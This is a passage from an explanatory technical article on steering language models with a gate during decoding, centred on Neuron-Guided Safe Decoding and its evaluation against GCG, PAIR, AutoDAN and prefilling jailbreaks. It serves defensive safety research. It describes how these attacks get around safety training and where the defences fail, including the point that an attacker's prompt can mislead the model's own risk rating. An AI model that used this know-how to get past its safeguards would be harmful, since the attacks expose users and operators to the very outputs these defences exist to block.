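# Steering a language model with a single neuron or scalar gate

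## What does a gate do during decoding, and what counts as a single neuron?

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. It writes by adding one piece to the end, then running again on the longer text. Steering means changing what the model writes while it runs, without changing its weights. Engineers steer by mixing in a second model's probabilities or by adding to the first model's internal state. Either method can do damage when it isn't needed. For example, steering toward caution may improve the reply to a dangerous request but spoil the reply to a harmless one. A gate is a small signal that controls whether steering applies, and how strongly, as the text grows.

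Some gates consist of one artificial neuron or one number. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding, a method for making chat models safer. Its gate is one neuron, which the researchers set by hand instead of training. Other papers use "single neuron" for objects that have little in common with this one. Knowing what happens between one token and the next helps to tell them apart.

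### How a model gets from text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. A transformer first turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a list of numbers called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of what follows. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Attention layers copy information from one position to another. Feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), sit between the attention layers and work on each position separately. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later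 layer cancels it. The term "hidden state" usually refers to this vector at a particular layer.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into logits, one raw score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}.$$

The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B has a residual stream of 896 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens (Jones, 2026, *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*).

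Decoding uses these probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, which can be adjusted with a temperature $T$. A high $T$ flattens the distribution, a low one sharpens it, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, keeping either a fixed number of the most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p). *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that greedy decoding can miss a good continuation that starts with a less likely token, and that deterministic decoding tends toward repetition.

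Each generated token becomes part of the input for every later step, so a gate that changes one token can redirect the rest of the answer. Under greedy decoding, a gate that shifts the probabilities changes the output only if it changes which token is most probable.

### Two forms of guidance

The first form works on the probabilities. Call the model whose output someone wants to guide the target model, and the second model, which supplies the guidance, the expert model. Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding takes its mixing rule from an earlier safety method, SafeDecoding:

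$$\tilde p(y) = p_{\text{target}}(y) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(y) - p_{\text{target}}(y)\big).$$

The guidance strength $\alpha$ runs from 0, which uses only the target model's probabilities, to 1, which uses only the expert's. Suppose the target model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.3, while a more cautious expert gives them 0.1 and 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the mixture gives "Sure" 0.55 and "Sorry" 0.35, so greedy decoding still picks "Sure". Above $\alpha = 0.3$, "Sorry" becomes more likely and the reply opens with a refusal. At $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, "Sure" has 0.35 and "Sorry" has 0.55. Mixing the probabilities only makes sense if both models use the same tokens, which is one reason to choose an expert from the target model's own family.

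Other methods combine logits. Wang and colleagues use the contrastive formula $\text{softmax}(z^+ + \alpha(z^+ - z^-))$, where $z^+$ comes from the expert and $z^-$ from a weaker or untuned model. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the pure expert and larger values extrapolate beyond it, so a guidance strength of 0.5 in one paper may not be comparable to 0.5 in another.

The second form of guidance works on the residual stream, before there are any probabilities to mix. It adds a fixed direction $v$, the steering vector, to the hidden state $h$:

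$$\tilde h = h + c\,v.$$

The number $c$ is the dose. (Most papers also call this $\alpha$, but a separate letter avoids confusion with the mixing weight.) The vector $v$ is usually a difference of averages. Jones ran eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones, such as a remark about a nine o'clock meeting, through Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. He recorded the residual stream after layer 12 at the last token of each sentence and subtracted the neutral average from the philosophical one. He then rescaled the result to the typical length of a residual vector at that layer, so a dose of 0.07 adds a vector 7% of that length. The difference before rescaling corresponded to a dose of about 0.043, which gives some idea of the size of a natural push.

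Mixing has a predictable effect on the current token, which can be calculated by hand from the two distributions. The effect of steering can't be calculated this way because the push passes through all the remaining layers before it reaches the logits. Steering also changes what later positions retrieve from the current one through attention, so it can affect the rest of the text even when the current token stays the same.

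### The gate

A gate is a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the guidance, whichever form the guidance takes:

$$\tilde p = p_{\text{target}} + g\,\alpha\,(p_{\text{expert}} - p_{\text{target}}), \qquad \tilde h = h + g\,c\,v.$$

The gate $g$ sets how much guidance applies during decoding, from none at $g = 0$, where the target model writes on its own, to full guidance at $g = 1$. A hard gate allows only those two values, while a soft gate also allows values between them. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) describes one steering method of each kind. CAST measures how closely the hidden state aligns with a stored "condition" direction and turns steering on when the alignment passes a threshold. DSAS uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state, and scales the steering by the probe's output. Both methods avoid constant steering because it also changes text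 that was already fine, which reduces fluency and accuracy.

With a hard gate and $\alpha = 1$, mixing becomes switching, so each token comes from one model or the other. *Select to Think* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this binary trigger to summarise earlier systems in which a small model calls on a large one.

Only the product $g\alpha$ (or $gc$) enters the formulas, so a gate fixed at 0.4 is equivalent to weaker guidance. A gate contributes something more only if its value varies, which can happen between prompts or between tokens. A per-prompt gate sets its value once, based on the request, and keeps it for the whole answer. For example, Ye and colleagues describe routing systems that send an entire question to the larger model if it seems hard. A per-token gate computes a new value at every step. Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding combines elements of both, with a guidance strength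 that stays fixed for each prompt and a hard gate that works token by token.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, make the same separation for steering. They call the choice of tokens "allocation" and the size of the push "magnitude", and they hold magnitude fixed to study allocation alone. They also distinguish gates by memory. A memoryless gate uses only the current hidden state, so it cannot distinguish a momentary dip from a sustained drift away from the desired behaviour. A gate that keeps a leaky running average of recent steps can distinguish them, because a drift builds up in the average while a dip fades.

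With greedy decoding, a soft gate that mixes the models' probabilities acts much like a hard gate whose threshold varies with how much the models disagree. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, every value of $g\alpha$ below 0.3 produces the same greedy output as no guidance. Under sampling, these intermediate values matter because they change how often each token is chosen.

### Three objects under one name

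The neuron in Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding is separate from both language models. It is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simplified model of a nerve cell. At each token, it receives one number, the disagreement between the target and expert distributions, and adds it to a total that leaks away over time. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, which sets $g$ to 1 for that token. The neuron does not receive the text or any hidden state as input, and its leak and threshold are constants.

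A trained logistic unit is a different thing. It takes the hidden state $h$, multiplies each of its numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$g = \sigma(\theta \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

This is the textbook artificial neuron. Co-LLM, the method in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (2024), applies one to the target model's last hidden state to choose which of two models writes the next token. The neuron adds only one parameter for each number in the hidden state, although training also updates the target model. Steering methods use learned gates too. The gate in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) is an affine function of the hidden state (a weighted sum plus a constant), and training adjusts nothing else. Its output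 isn't limited to the range from 0 to 1, so the gate and the dose are effectively a single number.

The MLP neuron, finally, is a part of the model itself. Nobody adds it; pretraining produced it along with all the others, and a single MLP layer typically holds about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, lay out its anatomy for the design that Llama, Qwen and OLMo models share. Each neuron has two reading vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, and one output vector, $w_{\text{out}}$. If $x$ is the residual stream after normalisation, which rescales it to a standard size, the neuron's activation is

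$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x),$$

and the neuron adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. Swish is a smooth function that passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. So the neuron becomes strongly active only when the stream points along $w_{\text{gate}}$, and the other reading vector then settles the sign. Depending on context the same neuron can add its output vector or subtract it. (The name $w_{\text{gate}}$ is an unlucky coincidence. It belongs to the neuron's internal arithmetic and has no connection with gates on guidance.)

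The output vectors of a layer's neurons are the columns of one matrix, the down-projection. Neuron $i$ writes to the residual stream only through column $i$, so its direct effect there always lies along one fixed line, however complicated the conditions that activate it.

A neuron can be used for steering by changing its activation. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), a study of investment bias in language models, adds a constant $\Delta$ to one neuron's activation at every token of the prompt and the reply. This adds $\Delta\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream at each position, which is ordinary steering with $w_{\text{out}}$ as the steering vector and $\Delta$ as its strength. Other experimenters overwrite the activation with a fixed value. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, points out that both operations move the stream along the same line, except in models such as Gemma-2 and Gemma-3,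 which normalise the MLP's output before adding it and so limit how far one neuron can move the stream. Later layers also normalise the stream before using it, so the effect of the change depends mainly on its size relative to the vector already there.

In these experiments, the single neuron provides the guidance. The gate is effectively fixed at 1, and the experimenter chooses when to adjust the neuron. Without intervention, though, an MLP neuron does have the form of a gated push, because a number computed from the hidden state multiplies a fixed direction. This may be why the two ideas are so easily conflated in the literature.

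Fereidouni and colleagues call each coordinate of the hidden state a "neuron". Unlike an MLP neuron, such a coordinate has no reading vectors or activation function of its own. Elhage and colleagues also argue that the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, because one could rotate the stream together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it and get the same model. Results about these coordinates do not carry over to MLP neurons.

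### A small switch on a large machine

One number can change how a model with billions of parameters behaves because the gate only picks between behaviours that the target model or the expert could already produce. A hard gate conveys at most one bit per token, "guide" or "don't", so the content of a refusal or a proof has to come from one of those two networks.

Work on reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought, gives this some support. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors inside an otherwise unchanged base model and found that they account for a large part of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The last-layer vector mostly affected the first generated token, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The base model supplied the rest of the solution. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking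 Models Learn When* (2025) builds a hybrid on the same idea, in which a base model writes the text and a classifier derived from a reasoning model determines when to apply vectors for particular reasoning behaviours. Even if such a hybrid performs well, its switch is less simple than it looks, because the timing depends on a fully trained reasoning model that also helped shape the vectors.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports contrary evidence from steering vectors for backtracking, the habit of stopping to reconsider an earlier step. Vectors from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack, but no vector from either model made the base model do it. The direction existed in both models, but only the reasoning model had learned to act on it. This need not conflict with the earlier result, because vectors trained to produce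 an effect may elicit behaviours that a plain difference of averages misses. Still, finding a direction inside a model does not prove that the model also has the behaviour.

### What to ask of a result

Any claim about one neuron or one number therefore needs a comparison that isolates what the signal adds to the guidance it controls. If an expert model makes answers safer when it is always on, a gated version that is equally safe shows at most that the expert can be used less often without losing safety. The Co-LLM paper tests its trained unit against a coin flip between the two models and against a rule that takes whichever model is more confident. Eshraghi and colleagues use a stricter comparison, in which every gate steers the same share of tokens with the same vector and dose. A random gate is then a fair baseline, because any remaining difference comes from the choice of tokens. For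 an MLP neuron, the matching control would be a push of equal size along another neuron's output vector.

It also matters how the signal's settings were chosen. Constants set by hand may overfit the benchmark they were chosen on, and a trained gate may have learned the format of its training prompts. Methods often combine the two. Co-LLM trains its unit but sets the threshold that turns the unit's output into a decision by searching on a small validation set for each dataset.

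Results may also depend on the prompts, model size and model family used in the test. The vectors of Sinii and colleagues transferred to other models in the same family, but that doesn't show whether they would transfer to other families. A rule that compares two probability distributions can at least run unchanged on any pair of models that share a vocabulary. A single MLP neuron can't be carried over this way. For example, Liu examines a neuron from earlier work on refusal, number 4258 in layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B. In a separately trained model, the neuron at that position would be unrelated, if the position exists at all.

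## How does Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding use one neuron as a gate?

Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding makes two changes to earlier methods in which a safety-trained expert guides a chat model by correcting its probabilities. First, the target model rates how dangerous the request looks before the reply begins, and this rating sets the guidance strength $\alpha$ for the whole reply. Second, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron switches the guidance on or off at each token.

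### SafeDecoding and its successor

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Xu, Jiang and colleagues observed in *SafeDecoding* (2024) that even when a successful jailbreak makes "Sure" by far the most probable first token, words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", still rank near the top. An expert model can therefore bring the refusal back by making those words more probable. Their expert is a copy of the target model. They gave the target 36 harmful requests, used GPT-4 to pick out the refusals, and fine-tuned the copy on them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

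At each guided token, SafeDecoding considers only tokens that rank high with both models, going down the two ranked lists until they have five tokens in common. It then applies the mixing formula with $\alpha = 3$, whereas Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding keeps $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The resulting score, $3p_{\text{expert}} - 2p_{\text{target}}$, goes past the expert's probability in the direction away from the target's. It is negative for any token that is more than a third less probable under the expert than under the target.

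SafeDecoding does this for the first two tokens of the reply, and the target writes the rest alone. This is a hard gate that depends only on position. Xu and colleagues worried that guiding every step would make answers slow and overcautious, and earlier work on attacks had found that getting a model to open with agreement was usually enough for the attack to succeed. But guarding the opening doesn't always work. In 31 of 250 responses, they saw the model refuse at first and then comply.

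*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) keeps the guidance on throughout the reply and varies its strength. Its expert is a separate, much smaller model. For example, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, guides Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion. Wang, Zhu and Cheng fine-tuned the expert to stop a harmful answer that has already begun. This also helps against prefilling attacks, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. SafeDecoding made little difference to such attacks in their tests.

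A small expert is also worse at most other tasks. With TinyLlama simply put into SafeDecoding, any $\alpha$ large enough to improve safety badly damaged the target's answers to maths problems. Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding therefore uses a signal from speculative sampling to determine when to rely on the expert. Speculative sampling speeds up generation by having the small model draft a few tokens (three in this case), which the large model checks in one pass. The "match ratio" is the share of output tokens in each block of seven that came from an accepted draft.

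While the match ratio is high, the method sets $\alpha$ to 0.3 for the Llama-2 models and mostly chooses among tokens that both models rank high. When the ratio falls below a threshold, initially 0.6, the method raises $\alpha$ to 0.8 and chooses from the union of both models' top ten tokens, so it can pick a refusal even when the target model ranks it very low. The threshold drops by 0.1 after every block that leaves the mode unchanged, which makes the weaker setting more likely as the reply goes on.

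This scheme reacts slowly. It can change mode only once every seven tokens, and the first block always runs in the weaker mode. It also never turns the guidance off. Shen and colleagues kept the small expert and its training, and replaced the match ratio with the neuron and the prompt rating. (They describe the earlier method as adjusting log-probabilities, but its published algorithm mixes plain probabilities, as theirs does.)

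### One token, step by step

Only the expert needs training, because the neuron's only constants, a leak constant $\tau$, a threshold and a reset value, are set by hand. TinyLlama is the expert for the Llama-2 chat models and for Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama. Llama-3.2-1B is the expert for Llama-3.1-8B, and a small Qwen3 model is the expert for Qwen3-8B.

At each token, the algorithm runs as follows:

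1. Both models read the prompt and the reply so far, and each produces its next-token probabilities.
2. The algorithm computes their disagreement, $I = \tfrac12\sum_y |p_{\text{target}}(y) - p_{\text{expert}}(y)|$.
3. The neuron updates its running total, $v \leftarrow (1 - 1/\tau)\,v + I$.
4. If $v$ is below the threshold, the target's most probable token goes into the reply.
5. If $v$ has reached the threshold, the neuron fires. The algorithm pools the top few tokens of each model, picks the one with the highest mixed probability $p_{\text{target}} + \alpha(p_{\text{expert}} - p_{\text{target}})$, and puts $v$ back to its reset value.

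The sum in step 2 is the L1 distance between the two distributions. Each distribution adds up to 1, so the sum can't exceed 2, and halving it keeps $I$ between 0 and 1. $I$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. In the earlier "Sure" and "Sorry" example, $I$ is 0.5 if both models give every other token the same probability, because turning one distribution into the other would require moving half of the probability.

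The update in step 3 comes from a standard equation for the voltage $V$ across a nerve cell's membrane:

$$\tau\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I.$$

Advancing this equation one token at a time, with $V_{\text{rest}} = 0$ and $R = \tau$, gives the rule above. If the disagreement stays constant, $v$ rises toward $\tau I$, so the neuron eventually fires only if $\tau I$ exceeds the threshold. A larger $\tau$ therefore lengthens the memory and also makes the neuron easier to fire.

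Both models have to run at every token, whether or not the neuron fires, because $I$ depends on both distributions. The gate limits the expert's influence on the text, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the expert.

### A worked run

Shen and colleagues don't report $\tau$, the reset value or the threshold for their main experiments. They write that the neuron's settings have "universal default values" but don't list them. One side experiment tries thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Another compares ways of measuring disagreement, and its scores for the L1 measure exactly match the first experiment's scores at a threshold of 1.0, so 1.0 was probably the default, at least in that comparison.

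The following run uses illustrative values of $\tau = 2$, a threshold of 1 and a reset value of 0. With $\tau = 2$, half of the total carries over from one token to the next.

| Token | Disagreement $I$ | Carried over | Total $v$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Target writes alone |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Target writes alone |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.675 | Target writes alone |
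| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3375 | 1.04 | Neuron fires, guidance applies, $v$ returns to 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Target writes alone |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Target writes alone |

The models disagree strongly at token 3, but the neuron doesn't fire until token 4, when the disagreement continues. Token 5 has the largest disagreement but gets no guidance, because the reset has just cleared the total.

With a threshold of 1 and a reset value of 0, no single token can make the neuron fire from zero, whatever the value of $\tau$. Softmax gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the two models' distributions always overlap a little and $I$ stays below 1. The target therefore always writes the first token alone, and the algorithm never guides two tokens in a row. SafeDecoding, by contrast, guides exactly the first two tokens. A lower threshold removes these limits. At 0.5, for example, the neuron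 can fire on the first token if the models disagree by that much.

A sample reply in the paper is consistent with the neuron firing late. The prompt is a GCG attack on Vicuna, so it contains odd-looking text found by automated search. Under Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding, the reply opens with cheerful agreement, restates the harmful request as the title of a guide, and only then refuses. The example doesn't show when the neuron fired, so the delay may have another cause, such as the neuron firing earlier without changing the chosen token.

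Mixing probabilities sometimes makes a model repeat itself. On the same prompt, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding repeats one sentence of refusal over and over. Shen and colleagues add a stopping rule to prevent this. Once the recent text contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", the model may write at most 128 more tokens. Emoji, control characters and runs of blank space also trigger the rule. In principle, the rule could affect safety, because it would also cut short a reply that refuses and later complies, a pattern Xu and colleagues saw in SafeDecoding. Shen and colleagues, however, describe it as a readability fix with no effect on safety.

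### How the neuron differs from a moving average

An exponential moving average is a leaky running average of the kind described earlier:

$$m_t = \left(1 - \tfrac1\tau\right) m_{t-1} + \tfrac1\tau I_t.$$

The neuron's update is the same except that it doesn't multiply the new input by $1/\tau$. If both start at zero, writing out the steps gives

$$v_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\tfrac1\tau\right)^{t-k} I_k = \tau\, m_t$$

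until the neuron first fires. Up to that point, the neuron's total is just the moving average multiplied by $\tau$. A neuron with threshold $\theta$ fires for the first time at exactly the token where the average reaches $\theta/\tau$. In the worked run, the average is 0.05, 0.075, 0.34 and 0.52, so it passes 0.5 at token 4, just as the neuron fires.

With matched thresholds, the neuron and a moving average first trigger at the same time, although Shen and colleagues argue that a moving average responds too slowly to sudden risk and that the neuron responds quickly while still retaining information about the past. With the same numerical threshold, the neuron is easier to trigger by a factor of $\tau$, which affects any test that compares them.

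Unlike the neuron, which resets after crossing the threshold, the moving average keeps its history. It rises to 0.66 at token 5 and falls to 0.43 at token 6, so a gate based on it would guide tokens 4 and 5, whereas the neuron guides only token 4. The difference grows if the disagreement lasts. With $I$ constant at 0.8, the average would keep the gate open from the second token onward, while the neuron would fire at every other token.

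It is less clear whether intermittent guidance is better. One guided token can be enough, because a model that has just written "I cannot" tends to finish the refusal. The target model, which usually writes better, then produces most of the text. But under a strong attack, the target can return to the harmful answer after each guided token.

### What the disagreement measures

Shen and colleagues treat a large $I$ as a sign that the reply may be turning unsafe. But $I$ measures only how far apart the two models are, and a small expert can disagree with a large target for other reasons. The expert may be wrong about the next step of a calculation, or the two may differ in style, which is how Wang, Zhu and Cheng explain why their method defended Vicuna less well than the Llama-2 models. The measure also doesn't show which model is safer. If the target were about to refuse and the expert about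 to comply, $I$ would be just as large, and the gate would push the reply toward compliance.

A related method, SecDecoding, takes the disagreement from a different pair of models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, run two small models alongside the target. One is an ordinary small model and the other is the same model after safety fine-tuning. Comparing a model with its own earlier version removes most differences of size and style, leaving mainly what the safety training changed. The method adds this change to the target's logits:

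$$\tilde z_t = z_t^{\text{target}} + \alpha_t\,(z_t^{\text{expert}} - z_t^{\text{small}}), \qquad \alpha_t = 10\,(1 - e^{-10 d_t})\,e^{-0.05(t-1)}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two small models' probabilities, taken only over tokens that are on a fixed safety list and reasonably likely under at least one of the models. At the first token, $d_t = 0.1$ gives a strength of 6.3 and $d_t = 0.5$ gives 9.9. The last factor halves the strength about every 14 tokens, so by token 100 the strength can't exceed 0.07.

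SecDecoding is therefore a soft gate whose value doesn't depend on earlier disagreement. Its signal is more specific to safety than $I$, but it requires a third model and offers little protection against a reply that turns harmful late. The neuron can fire at any point in the reply, but its activation doesn't distinguish dangerous disagreements from harmless ones, so Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding relies on the prompt rating to separate them.

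### The rating that sets the strength

The rating is the "self-reflection" in the paper's title. Before generation, the target model receives the user's request with instructions to act as a strict risk evaluator and not to answer it. It returns four whole numbers from 0 to 10:

- Severity ($S$) is how dangerous the subject is in itself, whatever story surrounds it.
- Actionability is how far the request seeks concrete steps, tools or quantities that someone could use.
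- Evasion is how hard the request tries to get around safety rules, for example through role-play or a claim that it is for research.
- Targeting is how specific the request is about real people, places or times.

If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two highest of the last three scores, the combined risk is

$$r = \max\left(S,\ \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{P_1+P_2}{2}\right).$$

The guidance strength $\alpha$ is 0.9 if $r$ exceeds 5, and 0.1 otherwise. Shen and colleagues chose two extreme values because, in tests with the rating removed, no single value of $\alpha$ kept the model both safe and useful.

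Severity affects $r$ more than any other score. A severity of 6 or more is enough for strong guidance, whatever the other scores. A severity of 0 rules out strong guidance, since even two scores of 10 bring $r$ only to 5. For severities between 0 and 6, the two highest remaining scores must average more than $10 - S$. For example, a request with severity 4, actionability 8 and evasion 6 gets $r = 5.5$ and strong guidance. If its actionability were 7 and its evasion 5, $r$ would be exactly 5 and $\alpha$ would fall to 0.1.

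The researchers give severity this role so that a dangerous subject doesn't count as low-risk just because the request lacks detail. They drop the lowest of the other three scores because they expect it to add mostly noise.

The paper also criticises earlier self-reflection methods for depending on a model's own unreliable sense of danger, but its own rating depends on it too. The target must judge the same text that an attacker wrote to mislead it. If it fails to recognise a disguised request, it sets its own guidance to the weak value. Judging a request may still be easier for a model than resisting it, and the instructions warn the model not to be misled by fictional or academic framing.

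### When a firing changes the text

Under greedy decoding, a firing matters only if it changes which token is most probable. Suppose the target prefers token $a$ and the expert prefers token $b$. Call the target's lead $L_T = p_{\text{target}}(a) - p_{\text{target}}(b)$ and the expert's lead $L_E = p_{\text{expert}}(b) - p_{\text{expert}}(a)$. The mixture gives the target's probabilities a weight of $1-\alpha$ and the expert's a weight of $\alpha$, so $b$ beats $a$ when $\alpha L_E > (1-\alpha)L_T$, or

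$$L_T < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,L_E.$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$, the factor in front of $L_E$ is 9. No lead can exceed 1, so the expert's choice wins whenever its lead is greater than about 0.11, whatever the target's lead. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor is 1/9, so the target's choice wins whenever its own lead is greater than about 0.11, whatever the expert's lead.

In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, the target puts "Sure" ahead by 0.3 and the expert puts "Sorry" ahead by 0.7. With strong guidance, "Sorry" wins if the target's lead is below 6.3, which it always is. With weak guidance, the limit is 0.078, so the reply still opens with "Sure". The neuron receives the same disagreement of 0.5 in both cases and may well fire in both.

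The rating therefore largely determines whether a firing changes the text. On a prompt rated 5 or below, the neuron can fire many times and change only those tokens for which the target's top candidates were almost equally likely. Firings then do little harm to ordinary answers, even when a small expert's predictions keep differing from the target's because the expert can't solve a maths problem. But the neuron can also do little to stop a jailbreak that the target has rated as harmless. On a prompt rated above 5, each firing almost lets the expert choose the token, so the timing of the firings can make a real difference to the reply.

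## How much of the safety gain comes from the neuron?

Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding sharply reduces the number of successful attacks on poorly defended models, but the published tests don't show how much of that reduction comes from the neuron. The neuron works alongside a trained expert, a prompt rating and a rule that ends a reply soon after a refusal, and Shen and colleagues mostly tested these parts together. Their one direct test of the neuron compares it with other gates at thresholds that probably aren't on the same scale.

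### The tests

The targets were Vicuna-7B, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each guided by an expert of about one billion parameters. Three attacks, GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, each produced a set of jailbreak prompts. Another test prefilled the reply with the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer.

Another language model, Qwen-max, rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). The attack success rate is the share of prompts that drew a harmful reply. The rates for the three jailbreak sets are all multiples of 2%, which implies about 50 prompts per set, so small differences on these sets could easily be due to chance. A result of 2% is one prompt in 50, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The prefilling results vary in steps of 0.3 points, which implies about 330 prompts.

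### Results for the whole method

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for one jailbreak set and one prefilling test.

| Target | Test | No defence | SafeDecoding | Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 76 | 4 | 28 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 10 prefilled tokens | 66.67 | 65.76 | 26.36 | 4.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | PAIR | 26 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
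| Llama-2-7B | 10 prefilled tokens | 26.36 | 29.70 | 13.94 | 3.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 prefilled tokens | 50.00 | 52.42 | 4.55 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | PAIR | 26 | 16 | 22 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 prefilled tokens | 2.73 | 11.82 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding helped Vicuna most. With 10 prefilled tokens, successful attacks fell from 220 of 330 to 16, compared with 87 under Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, which uses the same expert. On jailbreak prompts, however, SafeDecoding protected Vicuna at least as well without using a neuron. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attacks succeeded 0%, 4% and 0% of the time against SafeDecoding, and 4%, 6% and 2% of the time against Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding. The newer method's advantage over SafeDecoding is that it also handles prefilling.

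On Llama-3, the two methods that use the small expert perform similarly. They differ by four prompts out of 330 with 10 prefilled tokens, and their order reverses with 40. On Qwen3, prefilling rarely worked even without a defence. PAIR worked more often, and Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding reduced its success rate from 26% to 8%. But Self-Exam, which has the target model check its own output and needs no expert, also reached 8%.

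The comparison with Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding depends on whose figures one uses. Wang, Zhu and Cheng reported 10.91% for their own method on Vicuna with 10 prefilled tokens, less than half the 26.36% that Shen and colleagues measured. The undefended model scored about the same in both papers, so the attacks were probably of similar difficulty. Wang, Zhu and Cheng used stronger guidance for Vicuna than for Llama-2, and Shen and colleagues don't say whether they did the same. A difference in guidance can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Llama-2-7B has a similar gap (3.64% in the original paper and 13.94% in the rerun). Against the original figures, Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding is still ahead on Vicuna, but its lead on Llama-2-7B with 10 prefilled tokens shrinks to two prompts.

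### Using the same expert for a larger target

TinyLlama guided both sizes of Llama-2 in the paper's most direct test of whether a small expert can protect larger models without retraining. It mostly protected them on the jailbreak sets. Attack success on the 13B model was at most 2% on each set, while it reached 18% on PAIR without the defense.

The method protected the 13B model less well than the 7B model against prefilling attacks. On the 7B model, it prevented at least 70% of the attacks that had worked without it, whatever the length of the prefilled text. On the 13B model, it prevented only about 40% to 65% of them. Attacks on that model succeeded 8.18% of the time in one prefilling test and 12.12% in another, compared with 20% to 24% for the undefended model. With Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, the success rates in the same two tests were 14.85% and 11.52%. In their own paper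 on that method, Wang, Zhu and Cheng reported rates between 3.33% and 8.18% on this model.

Self-Reminder, a much simpler defence that adds a safety reminder to the prompt, also works well on Llama-2, where it kept the success rate of prefilling attacks below 1% on both model sizes. It was far less reliable on Vicuna, where 70% of the AutoDAN prompts still worked, and Shen and colleagues reasonably conclude that it depends too much on the target model's own training. Still, while the 13B result shows that a small expert can help protect a larger model of the same family, it doesn't show that this is the best way to do so. The paper reports no maths, instruction-following or over-refusal results for either Llama-2 model, so the side effects of this transfer are unknown.

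### Separating the algorithm from the expert

Better expert training could explain the gains over SafeDecoding, so Shen and colleagues also ran SafeDecoding with their own small expert. On Vicuna, attack success against this version rose to 92% on GCG and stayed at 53.94% with 10 prefilled tokens. They take this as strong evidence that the improvement comes from their algorithm's design.

The test shows that this expert isn't enough when it guides only the first two tokens. But the two algorithms also differ in guidance strength, in the tokens they consider and in whether they rate the prompt, and any of these differences could affect the result. For instance, pooling both models' top tokens keeps a refusal available even if only the expert favours it, whereas SafeDecoding can exclude that refusal. An algorithm that pools tokens this way and guides every token might do just as well without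 a neuron.

### The neuron against a moving average

Shen and colleagues came closest to testing the neuron itself in an experiment on Vicuna. They removed the prompt rating, fixed the guidance strength at 0.75 and changed only the gate, comparing the neuron with an exponential moving average and a gate based on second-order momentum. The table shows attack success for the neuron and the moving average.

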